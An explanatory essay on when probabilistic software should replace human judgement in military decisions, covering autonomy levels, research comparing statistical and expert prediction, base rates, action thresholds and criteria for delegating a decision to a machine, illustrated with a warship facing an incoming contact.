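# When automated decisions based on probability should replace human judgement in military and defence systems

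## Which part of a military decision is handed to the machine

Armed forces use software to find objects, identify them, predict what they will do and, in some weapons, fire at them. Much of this software is probabilistic. A model uses sensor data to estimate how likely something is, and a rule turns that estimate into an action. Commanders can automate all or any of these steps.

Suppose a warship's radar detects a small object 18 kilometres away, closing at 600 metres a second. If it is a missile aimed at the ship, it will arrive in thirty seconds. In that time the crew has several different jobs. They gather evidence on the object's position, height and speed, and on whether it replies to the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They list options, such as firing an interceptor, jamming, turning, or waiting for another radar sweep. They predict what would follow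 from each option, and those predictions depend almost entirely on how likely the object is to be hostile. They value the outcomes, which means deciding how much worse it would be to lose the ship than to kill a friendly pilot. Finally, they choose an option and carry it out.

Researchers divide this process in slightly different ways. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide it into data, prediction, judgement and action, and match these to the "OODA loop" of military writing (observe, orient, decide, act). By prediction they mean filling in missing information, so "that is a missile" and "it will hit us" are both predictions. By judgement they mean deciding how much each outcome is worth. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who study how people work with machines, also list four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing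 it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Their list treats valuing outcomes as part of selection instead of a separate function. The distinction matters for weapons, because "fire now" depends on both a forecast and a value trade-off (a judgement of how much of one good is worth a loss of another). A machine that is excellent at the forecast may have nothing to contribute to the trade-off.

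The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. The definition applies to one function at a time, and Goldfarb and Lindsay describe militaries automating the decision cycle in the same way. Industrial machinery took over much of the acting, by moving troops and delivering fire at a distance. Digital networks then took over much of the observing. Machine learning is now taking over some of the orienting, which means interpreting what the sensors deliver. Each step created new work elsewhere. Guided munitions, for example, let smaller forces do more, but those forces needed more complicated command.

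A weapon described as "autonomous" can also leave the selection of targets to people while software does most of the work before and after it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drones' software could correct the flight path after the radio link failed, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact.

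Valuing differs from the other parts of a decision because people have to supply the values, even though software can apply them very fast. People can, however, supply them in advance. Before entering a dangerous strait, the captain might order the ship's system to engage anything that comes within a certain distance above a certain speed and gives no friendly reply. The captain has then made the trade-off between the ship and a friendly pilot before seeing the object. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this prespecified judgement, and they note that it lets one human judgement govern many situations, which also moves decisions towards the top of an organisation.

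Their example of where it works and where it stops working comes from medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so the system's designer can write the treatment in. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies with the patient, and a doctor has to judge each case. Responding to an incoming missile is much more like the first kind of diagnosis, but deciding whether to strike a building with people in it usually requires case-by-case judgement, as treating depression does.

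### How much the person keeps

A decision-support system is software that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. As a result, the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, as an explainer by the Turkish broadcaster Anews noted in November 2026.

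Many arrangements lie between a display screen and a weapon of that kind. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known scale of them, and PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised version with eight steps. The table condenses that version, applies it to the ship, and adds the military shorthand for where the person stands relative to the decision "loop".

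| What the software does | If the operator does nothing | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests options, perhaps recommending one | The ship holds fire | In the loop |
| Chooses an action and performs it if the operator approves | The ship holds fire | In the loop |
| Chooses an action and performs it unless the operator disapproves | The ship fires | On the loop |
| Performs the action, then informs the operator | The ship fires | Out of the loop |
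| Does everything autonomously | The ship fires | Out of the loop |

A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can stop an action the machine has begun, and a person out of the loop can do neither. The on-the-loop arrangement needs the most attention. Its screen and software might be identical to those of a system that requires approval, but if the operator is distracted, the link is jammed or the operator hesitates for ten seconds, it fires, whereas the approval system holds fire.

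Governments do not agree on official definitions, but most discussions refer to those in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the department to review and update in June 2026. The department classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, prioritise those selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target. These are most of the steps in what CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, calls the "detect-to-engage" sequence. An *operator-supervised* weapon selects targets itself while an operator can override it, and the department counts it as autonomous. Many people use "autonomous" more narrowly, to mean only that nobody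 can intervene.

Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. It cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target), as a weapon with nobody in or on the loop. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

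The degree of delegation often depends on orders and settings as much as on hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is a person in the loop. The same drone therefore fits two categories, and presumably could fit a third if a commander chose, so inspecting its hardware would not show which one applies.

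This makes changes in doctrine as important as new machines. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that April. The new text contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That is a move from the second row of the table to the third. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so this does not contradict what the doctrine says about future systems.

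The boundary is also unclear at the decision-support end. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system itself, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. The argument has some merit, because an officer who approves one of four targets on a screen chooses only among those four. If the software excluded a fifth possibility or never listed "wait", the officer's approval does not correct the omission.

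### Rules, statistical models and language models

None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the three main kinds of software that can automate a decision treat probability very differently.

A fixed rule does not calculate probabilities when it runs. For example, the system fires if an object is close enough and fast enough and gives no reply. Whoever wrote the rule may have thought in probabilities, for instance by picking a speed that few harmless objects reach, but the system does not use that reasoning and cannot report that a contact only just met the conditions. Weapons that can attack without an operator's further approval predate the current wave of AI. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radar emitters, and that arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

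Engineers fit a statistical model to records of past radar tracks whose identity they know. For a new track, the model returns a probability that it is hostile, say 0.93. Someone has to add a second component to turn that probability into an action, and the same probability can be used to display a coloured symbol or to fire a gun.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, compute probabilities for the next fragment of text. An officer who asks one how likely a contact is to be hostile may get the answer "90 per cent", but that figure is itself generated text and may not be based on any count of past contacts. It might still be a good estimate, but until someone has compared many such answers with what the contacts turned out to be, it deserves less trust than the 0.93. These models show more promise for listing options and reading large volumes of reports. Scale AI, a company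 that sells to the Pentagon, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI systems that would take incoming data and plan, test and execute actions in several steps. That is staff work done over hours or days, much longer than the ship's thirty seconds.

### What the probabilities mean

The *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group, regardless of the evidence in a particular case. For example, the base rate of attacks among fast contacts in a peacetime strait might be one in a thousand. A *false alarm* is a harmless object or event that the system classifies as hostile, such as a friendly jet that it labels a missile.

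The share of alarms that are real depends on both the system's error rates and how common attacks are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a system correctly flags 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts. If 100 of the 100,000 contacts in a strait are attacks, the system flags 99 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless contacts. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are real. In a war where half of all fast contacts are attacks, the same system's alarms are real 99% of the time. The system is 99% accurate in both cases, so a captain can't decide how to respond to an alarm from that figure alone.

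*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the contacts it rates as 90% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. Checking this requires a record of outcomes. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If one in a thousand contacts in the peacetime strait is hostile, a system that gave every contact that probability would be perfectly calibrated there, but it could not tell an attack from an airliner.

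All of these terms apply only where there is a group of similar cases to count. The economist Frank Knight used this condition to distinguish risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under *risk*, the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under *uncertainty*, no one can form such a group, generally because the situation is too nearly unique. How often a tested radar mistakes a flock of birds for a missile is a matter of risk, while whether a particular rival government will go to war over the sinking of its flagship is a matter of uncertainty.

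Knight was writing about business, and he qualified the distinction in ways that people who borrow it tend to leave out. He thought the difference was one of degree, since even opinions about unique events show some regularity in large enough groups. He also observed that someone judging a single case states an opinion as odds, as if counting successes over many trials, and then feels about it as they would about any other probability. The second point is more troubling for military software. An 80% for the flock of birds looks the same as an 80% for the rival government, and an automatic rule will treat them the same unless its designers build the difference in.

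### The question

The question of whether machines should make military decisions is too broad to answer unless it specifies which decisions, under which conditions, and compared with which human alternative.

To decide which tasks to automate, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort them by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgement is well defined or difficult. They favour automation when data are plentiful and judgement is well defined, as in logistics and administration, and people when data are sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. When data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, as in intelligence and planning, they expect people and machines to work together. The dangerous combination is well-defined judgement and sparse data, because a machine with precise instructions but a poor picture of the world may fire on civilians or friendly forces. The scheme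 is useful, but it leaves out time. The ship may have only moderate data about an unfamiliar object, which is a reason to leave the decision to a person, but thirty seconds may be too short for anyone to make it.

The case for delegating a decision to a machine therefore needs to state the human alternative. It could be a rested officer with a full picture, or a tired one with half a minute to decide. If the officer already has the machine's estimate on the screen, delegating further can only add speed or reduce human error in the final step. Sometimes the alternative is to avoid the situation altogether, for example by keeping the ship out of the strait.

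Whether machines predict better than people is a separate question from whether they should be allowed to act, and the less accurate predictor may be the right one to make the decision. Suppose an officer identifies contacts correctly 98 times in 100 when given two minutes, and software gets 95 in 100 right in one second. If only thirty seconds remain, the software should be compared with what the officer can do in thirty seconds, which may be much worse than 95 in 100. Now suppose software forecasts better than any analyst whether a certain commander will be in a certain house next Tuesday. Its accuracy does not determine how many of the neighbours' lives the strike is worth, and because Tuesday is days away, a person can use the forecast and still make the decision.

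## When statistical prediction beats expert judgement

Psychologists and sociologists began comparing expert judgement with simple formulas almost a century ago, in prisons, hospitals and universities. These settings suited the comparison because experts there made predictions about people and someone later recorded the outcomes.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted the ones that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,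 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) say they believe this was the earliest comparison of its kind.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gathered about 20 such studies in a 1954 book that compared two ways of combining the same information. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the evidence, alone or with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In *statistical* prediction, a fixed procedure combines the evidence and can be as simple as Burgess's count. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but after his successors corrected a statistical error in it, the statistical method had done at least as well in every study. In one study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading an eight-page personal record and a set of test scores and then interviewing each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's school grades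 matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review since then, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, including medical diagnosis, psychiatric treatment, college grades, parole violations, business failures and success in military training. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In one version of the analysis, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favoured the expert (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). In the preliminary analysis that Grove and Meehl describe, a gap of 60% correct against 50% was enough to count one method as better.

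The comparison, if anything, favoured the experts, because the reviewers left out any study in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. In most of the studies they kept, the expert had extra information. The few studies in which the experts did better were not concentrated in any one field or profession, so they give no basis for leaving any particular kind of prediction to people. Experience made little difference to the experts' accuracy.

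Still, almost half the studies ended in a tie. Supporters of formulas count ties in their favour because formulas are cheap. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a sensible tiebreaker in college admissions but a poor one for weapons, where the argument for the machine would have to be that it is faster.

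### Why simple formulas do better

Unlike a person, a formula gives the same answer to the same evidence every time. An officer who sees identical radar tracks on two nights may call one hostile and the other harmless because he is tired, or because the previous contact turned out to be a missile.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg measured how much this matters. He asked 29 clinicians to decide, from personality test scores, which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then fitted an equation to predict each clinician's answers, without using the correct diagnoses. The equations turned out to be more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each equation contained only the clinician's own opinions about which scores matter, so the improvement had to come from applying those opinions consistently. The effect is small, but researchers have replicated it in 15 studies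 of different tasks.

Formulas that weight every factor equally often do nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges who received immediate feedback on 861 trials still did much worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight. Experts also tend to neglect base rates when they discuss an individual case, a habit Meehl complained about. This would be dangerous in a strait where one fast contact in a thousand is an attack.

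People can be good observers even when a formula makes better predictions than they do. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists rated patients on 30 items, many of them quite impressionistic, and a scale added up the ratings. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff's own forecasts identified 52%. In a navy, a sonar operator could similarly rate how much a sound resembles a submarine's, and software could combine that rating with the other evidence.

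### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. It would be absurd to stick with 84% after learning that the professor has broken a leg and is immobilised in a hip cast.

For a military equivalent, suppose a ship's software rates a contact 93% likely to be hostile. If the captain has just heard over the radio that a friendly jet whose automatic reply has failed is returning on exactly that bearing, the captain should ignore the software's rating.

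Experts too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl point out that anyone can confirm a real broken leg almost with certainty, and that it almost completely determines the outcome. Impressions such as "he seemed sincere at the parole hearing" or "that aircraft is flying aggressively" meet neither condition.

They also use arithmetic to argue that experts override formulas wrongly more often than rightly. Suppose an officer and a formula each classify 1,000 contacts as hostile or harmless (the numbers are invented). They agree on 900, so those contacts affect both scores equally. On each of the remaining 100, exactly one of them is right. If the officer were right on more than 50 of these, the officer would have the better overall score. The studies generally find that experts score no better than formulas overall,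 so experts must generally be right in at most half of the disagreements.

This is a good argument against trusting disagreement in general, but Grove and Meehl acknowledge that it doesn't show that deliberate overrides fail. Many disagreements come from ordinary inconsistency, not from special facts. If 80 of the 100 disagreements are of this sort and the officer is right in 30 of them, while the other 20 are deliberate overrides and the officer is right in 15, then the officer alone scores 915 and the formula alone scores 925. The formula with the officer's 20 overrides scores 935.

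In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They provisionally advised allowing overrides, but only for very strong reasons. For a weapon, it also matters whether the override stops an attack or starts one. An officer who can override the software only to hold fire might be wrong most of the time and still be useful on balance, if the few correct overrides save an airliner and the incorrect ones do little harm.

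### From clinics to combat

How much of this carries over to war is unclear, and the gaps don't all favour the same side.

The 2000 review covered human health and behaviour, and excluded studies of subjects such as horse races and weather. Deciding whether a radar contact is a missile is a different sort of problem, with physical measurements that arrive faster than a person can read them. The review's figure of 10% therefore can't be used to estimate a machine's advantage at that task, which could be much larger. Time pressure may also increase the advantage, because an officer might have thirty seconds to decide, while the psychiatrists in these studies could think about a patient for the length of a case conference.

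Other differences favour the officer. Enemies have good reason to study a formula in order to defeat it, which patients rarely do with a diagnostic one. Researchers could score the civilian predictions because they found out what happened to the students and parolees, but a crew that destroys a contact at long range may never find out what it was. A hit rate also gives every mistake equal weight, so a formula with a better hit rate could still make more of the mistakes that kill civilians.

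Some of the studies are military, but they cover questions such as which recruits will complete aircrew training. They provide useful evidence about peacetime personnel decisions, but very little about choosing targets.

### When experience produces real skill

If the civilian averages don't transfer, it is better to ask what made experts good or bad in each setting and look for the same features in military work. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing views of expert intuition, tried to do this.

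Gary Klein, who spent his career admiring experts, studied commanders of firefighting companies. They usually considered only one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. They could do this because more than a decade of fires had taught them what a building looks like before it collapses. Daniel Kahneman documented mistakes throughout his career. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood them and could predict how well they would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but knowing this did not weaken his confidence about the next candidate.

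Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. People who pick individual stocks fail the first, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

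Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the two conditions, and skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at a related one. An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters, but poor performance among intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. An officer might therefore be very good at reading a radar picture but no better than a newspaper reader at guessing what the enemy's government will do next month, while speaking with the same authority about both.

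Kahneman and Klein classify warfare with poker, as an environment that is uncertain but has valid cues, so good moves reliably improve the odds. Warfare does seem to have such cues, but officers have less opportunity to learn them than poker players do. A poker player plays thousands of hands and sees the result of each within minutes. Most officers fight in few battles, and it is often unclear for years whether a decision caused a victory or just didn't prevent it. Exercises provide more practice, but the quality of their feedback depends on how accurate their designers' assumptions are.

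### The same test for machines

A statistical model, like a nurse, needs valid cues. If nothing the sensors measure distinguishes a missile from a jet, the model can't distinguish them either. The model also needs feedback, in the form of past cases with known outcomes. Feedback that takes ten years to collect hinders a model much less than it hinders a person, but wrong feedback is a serious problem. Suppose an armed force recorded everyone it killed in an air strike as a combatant. A model trained on those records would learn that the force's targeting was nearly perfect, much as the physician came to believe that he could foresee typhoid.

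Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm:

- The designers are confident that they have the right variables.
- They can measure the outcome reliably.
- They have a body of similar cases.
- The benefits justify the cost of building it.
- Conditions are unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete.

The requirement for similar cases is harder to meet than it looks, because a person has to decide what counts as similar. A navy could compare a contact with all fast contacts, with those in this strait, or with those in this strait at night during a ceasefire. Each group gives a different probability, and each probability is a correct frequency for its group. The narrower groups fit the case better but contain fewer examples. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts are enough to produce 1,024 groups. If the navy narrows the group far enough,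 too few examples remain to measure a probability, and what Knight calls risk becomes what he calls uncertainty.

Where the conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to have a clear advantage when cues are either weak or very strong. When cues are weak, as in predicting which borrowers will default, people miss faint regularities or apply them inconsistently. When cues are so strong that almost every decision is easy, as in running an airport's automatic trains, people occasionally stop paying attention. Between these extremes, an experienced person with good feedback will usually find whatever cues there are.

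Grove and Meehl are less worried than Kahneman and Klein about formulas going out of date. They argue that experts also learned their jobs under the old conditions, and that an organisation can recheck a formula every few years. This is fair for a parole board, but an army at war may not have a few years. Kahneman and Klein also say that one mark of expertise is noticing when a case is unusual.

### What becomes scarce when prediction is cheap

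Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, accept that machines have become good at prediction but conclude that AI makes people more important in war. They argue from economics that when a good becomes cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, but a prediction is useless without data to base it on and a judgement about what to do with it, so good data and clear judgement become more valuable.

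A bank has records of thousands of loans and a clear goal, which is to get its money back. Armies often have neither that much data nor such a clear goal. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, quotes him as saying that "the most difficult problems in war are information and strategy", and that the conditions that make AI work in commerce are hardest to meet in a military environment.

The argument is persuasive about armed forces as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether a person should be present when a particular weapon fires. Judgement can become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. When judgement is specified in advance, a captain's one good engagement rule becomes more valuable, and the officers who used to make a thousand separate decisions are no longer needed to make them. In their 2020 report, Goldfarb and Lindsay instead predicted that even junior personnel would have to interpret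 politics and local conditions to guide the machines. Which outcome occurs depends on how much the thousand situations differ in ways that affect the right action.

Their scheme for sorting tasks, by whether data are plentiful and judgement well defined, fits logistics well, for example in forecasting demand for helicopter gearboxes. Mechanics know roughly what wears a gearbox out, they log every failure, and a large fleet produces many similar cases. A wrong forecast usually means a spare part in the wrong depot. This satisfies Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as bank loans do, at least in peacetime. In war, helicopters fly harder and from dustier places than the records cover. Shortages also change the type of decision. If there are four gearboxes for nine grounded helicopters, somebody has to decide which units go without, which is a value trade-off. Software can order parts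 when supplies are normal, but a commander should take over allocating them when they run short.

Target recognition includes at least two tasks that people often discuss as one. The first is identifying objects. Tanks have a characteristic shape, and an army can photograph thousands of them and know for certain that they are tanks. The cues are valid and the outcomes measurable, which is presumably why photo interpreters become skilled, and a machine can learn from the same photographs (camouflage and decoys are a separate problem). The second task is judging whether a person is a fighter. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a guard or a farmer, and may look exactly the same on camera in each case. Often nobody establishes afterwards which he was, so the records contain guesses. A high accuracy score on vehicles is therefore almost no evidence of how well the same system will do on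 people.

Strategic prediction is difficult for both experts and machines. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Earlier research by Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Machines lack training data for the same reasons that the 2025 study gives for why such officials are hard to grade: the events are rare, practitioners seldom state how sure they are, and the most important judgements are often secret.

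Formulas beat experts at predicting loan defaults because defaults follow faint regularities that can be found in a long record of past loans. Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political forecasting has practically no regularities at all. If so, an algorithm would have no patterns to apply consistently. The case for replacing people requires evidence that the replacement does better, as well as evidence that people do badly. For questions such as whether a blockade will start a war, it is hard to see where evidence for the replacement would come from. A more modest remedy is Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. It doesn't predict anything, but it gives people a reason to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

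### Whether language models change the argument

Meehl's formulas could use only the facts that someone had entered, and most military information is in prose. Grove and Meehl argued that researchers can encode anything written down, for example by counting how often informants describe a person as aggressive. Large language models make this encoding easy, so patrol reports, intercepted messages and maintenance notes can all become inputs to a prediction.

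However, giving a model more information about each case does not give it more outcomes to learn from. Training it on every document about the naval blockades of the past century would add much more detail about each blockade, but the number of blockades would stay the same. The added detail helps much more with gearboxes, where outcomes are plentiful and some of the evidence is in mechanics' notes, than with strategy, where outcomes are few.

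Language models also weaken the broken-leg exception. The cinema formula failed because it lacked something any person knows, which is what a hip cast does. A language model's training text includes that information. If the captain's radio message reaches the software as text, the model might well produce the right conclusion. People then have an advantage only through facts the software hasn't received, and the number of those facts depends on the ship's communications as well as the captain's wisdom.

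A language model, however, can lack the consistency that made formulas better than expert judgement. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, or change its answer when an officer rewords the report. Engineers can reduce this variation through the model's settings, but they can't easily guarantee that two descriptions of the same event will produce the same estimate.

Copying the design of the electroshock study could keep the advantages of both. The language model would take the psychiatrists' place and rate each report on a fixed list of questions, and an ordinary formula would combine the ratings. Analysts could then reword the same report several ways to check whether the ratings stay the same. Where the outcome becomes known, they could also compare it with the formula's estimate.

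## How a probability becomes an order to act

Deciding whether a ship should fire requires an *action threshold*, the probability above which firing has a lower expected loss than holding fire. Even a well-calibrated estimate doesn't settle the decision alone, because a 9% chance that a contact is a missile may seem low to someone worried about killing a friendly pilot and alarmingly high to the crew the missile might hit.

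The threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let W be the loss from firing wrongly, at something harmless, and M the loss from wrongly holding fire when the contact is a missile. Let p be the probability that it is a missile. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake only if the contact is a missile, so its expected loss is p × M. The two are equal at

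p* = W / (W + M)

and above that probability the ship should fire. If shooting down a harmless aircraft would be ten times as bad as letting the missile through (W = 10M), the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If letting the missile through would be twenty times as bad (M = 20W), it is 1/21, or about 5%.

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the captain can compare the two mistakes without assigning a value to either. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the rule for machine learning in general and notes that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Firing at 9% follows the same reasoning, but a mistaken shot cannot be reversed the way a refused payment can.

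Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which in effect sets the threshold at 50%. If a navy buys software that only labels contacts "hostile" or "harmless", it may therefore be treating both kinds of mislabelling as equally bad, even though nobody decided that they are.

W and M also have to measure the difference the decision makes. If an interceptor stops four missiles in five, the ship would still be lost one time in five after firing, so M is four-fifths of the loss of the ship.

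### The same alarm in peace and in war

A hypothetical sensor flags 99% of missiles and 0.1% of harmless tracks. In a peacetime strait where one track in 10,000 is a missile, a million tracks produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a flagged track has about a 9% chance of being a missile. In a war where one track in two is a missile, the chance is about 99.9%.

| Probability that a flagged track is hostile | Threshold 91% (W = 10M) | Threshold 5% (M = 20W) |
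|---|---|---|
| 9% (one track in 10,000 is hostile) | Hold fire | Fire |
| 99.9% (one track in two is hostile) | Fire | Fire |

For every million tracks, the peacetime ship with the 5% threshold fires at about 1,000 harmless objects and 99 missiles. By the captain's stated values this is justified, since the wrong shots do 1,000W of harm and the right ones prevent 99M, which is 1,980W. If the captain finds that result unacceptable, M = 20W does not reflect his actual values.

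He may have been thinking of stray drones, but some of the objects were airliners. Elkan allows costs to differ from case to case. For example, approving a fraudulent payment costs more when the payment is larger. W is small for a weather balloon and very large for an aircraft with 300 people on board, so the threshold should be much higher near a commercial air route.

Software can also report the wrong one of these probabilities. Because missiles are rare, engineers often train a model on a balanced set of records. If half of the training tracks were missiles, the software will give a flagged track a 99.9% probability of being a missile, even in peacetime. Elkan proves a formula that corrects this without retraining. Expressed as odds, 99.9% is about 990 to 1. Peacetime has one missile for every 9,999 harmless tracks, so the engineer divides 990 by 9,999 and gets odds of about 0.1 to 1,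 which is a probability of about 9%. The correction works only if someone knows the new base rate and if missiles and harmless objects still look as they did in the records, which war can easily change.

Base rates in war can be very lopsided. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while their own side flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. About 60 batteries were operating, so there may have been millions of occasions on which a battery could misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even one error per million occasions would then produce several misidentifications.

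### When the machine should act instead of a person

The threshold determines whether a probability is high enough to act on, but not whether a machine or a person should apply it. Under the delegation rule, the machine should act when its expected loss is lower than the person's expected loss plus the loss from waiting for the person.

Suppose the expected loss is 4 if the machine decides and 2 if an officer does. If waiting for the officer adds a loss of 3, the officer's total is 5 and the machine should act, even though the officer has better judgement. If waiting adds only 1, the officer's total is 3 and the officer should decide.

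*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a method for the part of this comparison that concerns accuracy. It combines the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms with the loss from each outcome and the base rate of failures. A change in the base rate alone can reverse the answer. Suppose software misses 1% of missiles and fires at 2% of harmless tracks, an officer misses 10% of missiles and fires at 0.5% of harmless tracks, and either mistake counts as a loss of 100. If half of all tracks are hostile, the expected loss per track is 1.5 for the software and 5.25 for the officer. If one track in a thousand is hostile, it is about 2 for the software and 0.5 for the officer. The navy should therefore use the software in war, when many tracks are hostile, and the officer in peacetime, when few are.

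This is a reason to let commanders switch delegation on and off. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues more generally that designers should ask "who does what and when", because a person who outperforms a machine in the morning may not do so when tired or rushed. His example is airline pilots, who usually steer during take-off and often hand the task to the autopilot once cruising.

The person's expected loss also has to come from evidence, and it is not zero. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, CNN, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the Gulf states. All six crew members survived. The US military was still investigating the cause at the time, but *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National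 News) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles. If so, having a pilot in the cockpit did not prevent the misidentification. One incident can't establish how often pilots make this mistake, and a fair comparison with an automated system would need that rate.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion left out time. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a 1999 analysis in which Inagaki added it and gave control to the automation when a person could not respond effectively in time.

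*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two ways that delay can cause losses. Under urgency, the loss grows with every moment of waiting. Under a deadline, waiting causes little or no loss until a cut-off and a large loss after it. A single incoming missile is closer to a deadline. If the ship has thirty seconds and must launch its interceptor at least twelve seconds before impact, an officer can take up to eighteen seconds to decide without losing anything, but taking longer may lose the ship. The navy therefore needs to know how often officers take longer than eighteen seconds, and their average reaction time is a poor guide to that.

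Waiting can also be useful, because another radar sweep may settle the question. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) studied this trade-off with Protos, an experimental program for emergency medicine that decided how long to keep calculating before making a recommendation. In one test, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which required a dangerous treatment, or a minor reaction. Protos calculated for 20 seconds when the benefit of the treatment declined quickly with delay, and for 40 seconds when it declined more slowly. It recommended against the dangerous treatment both times.

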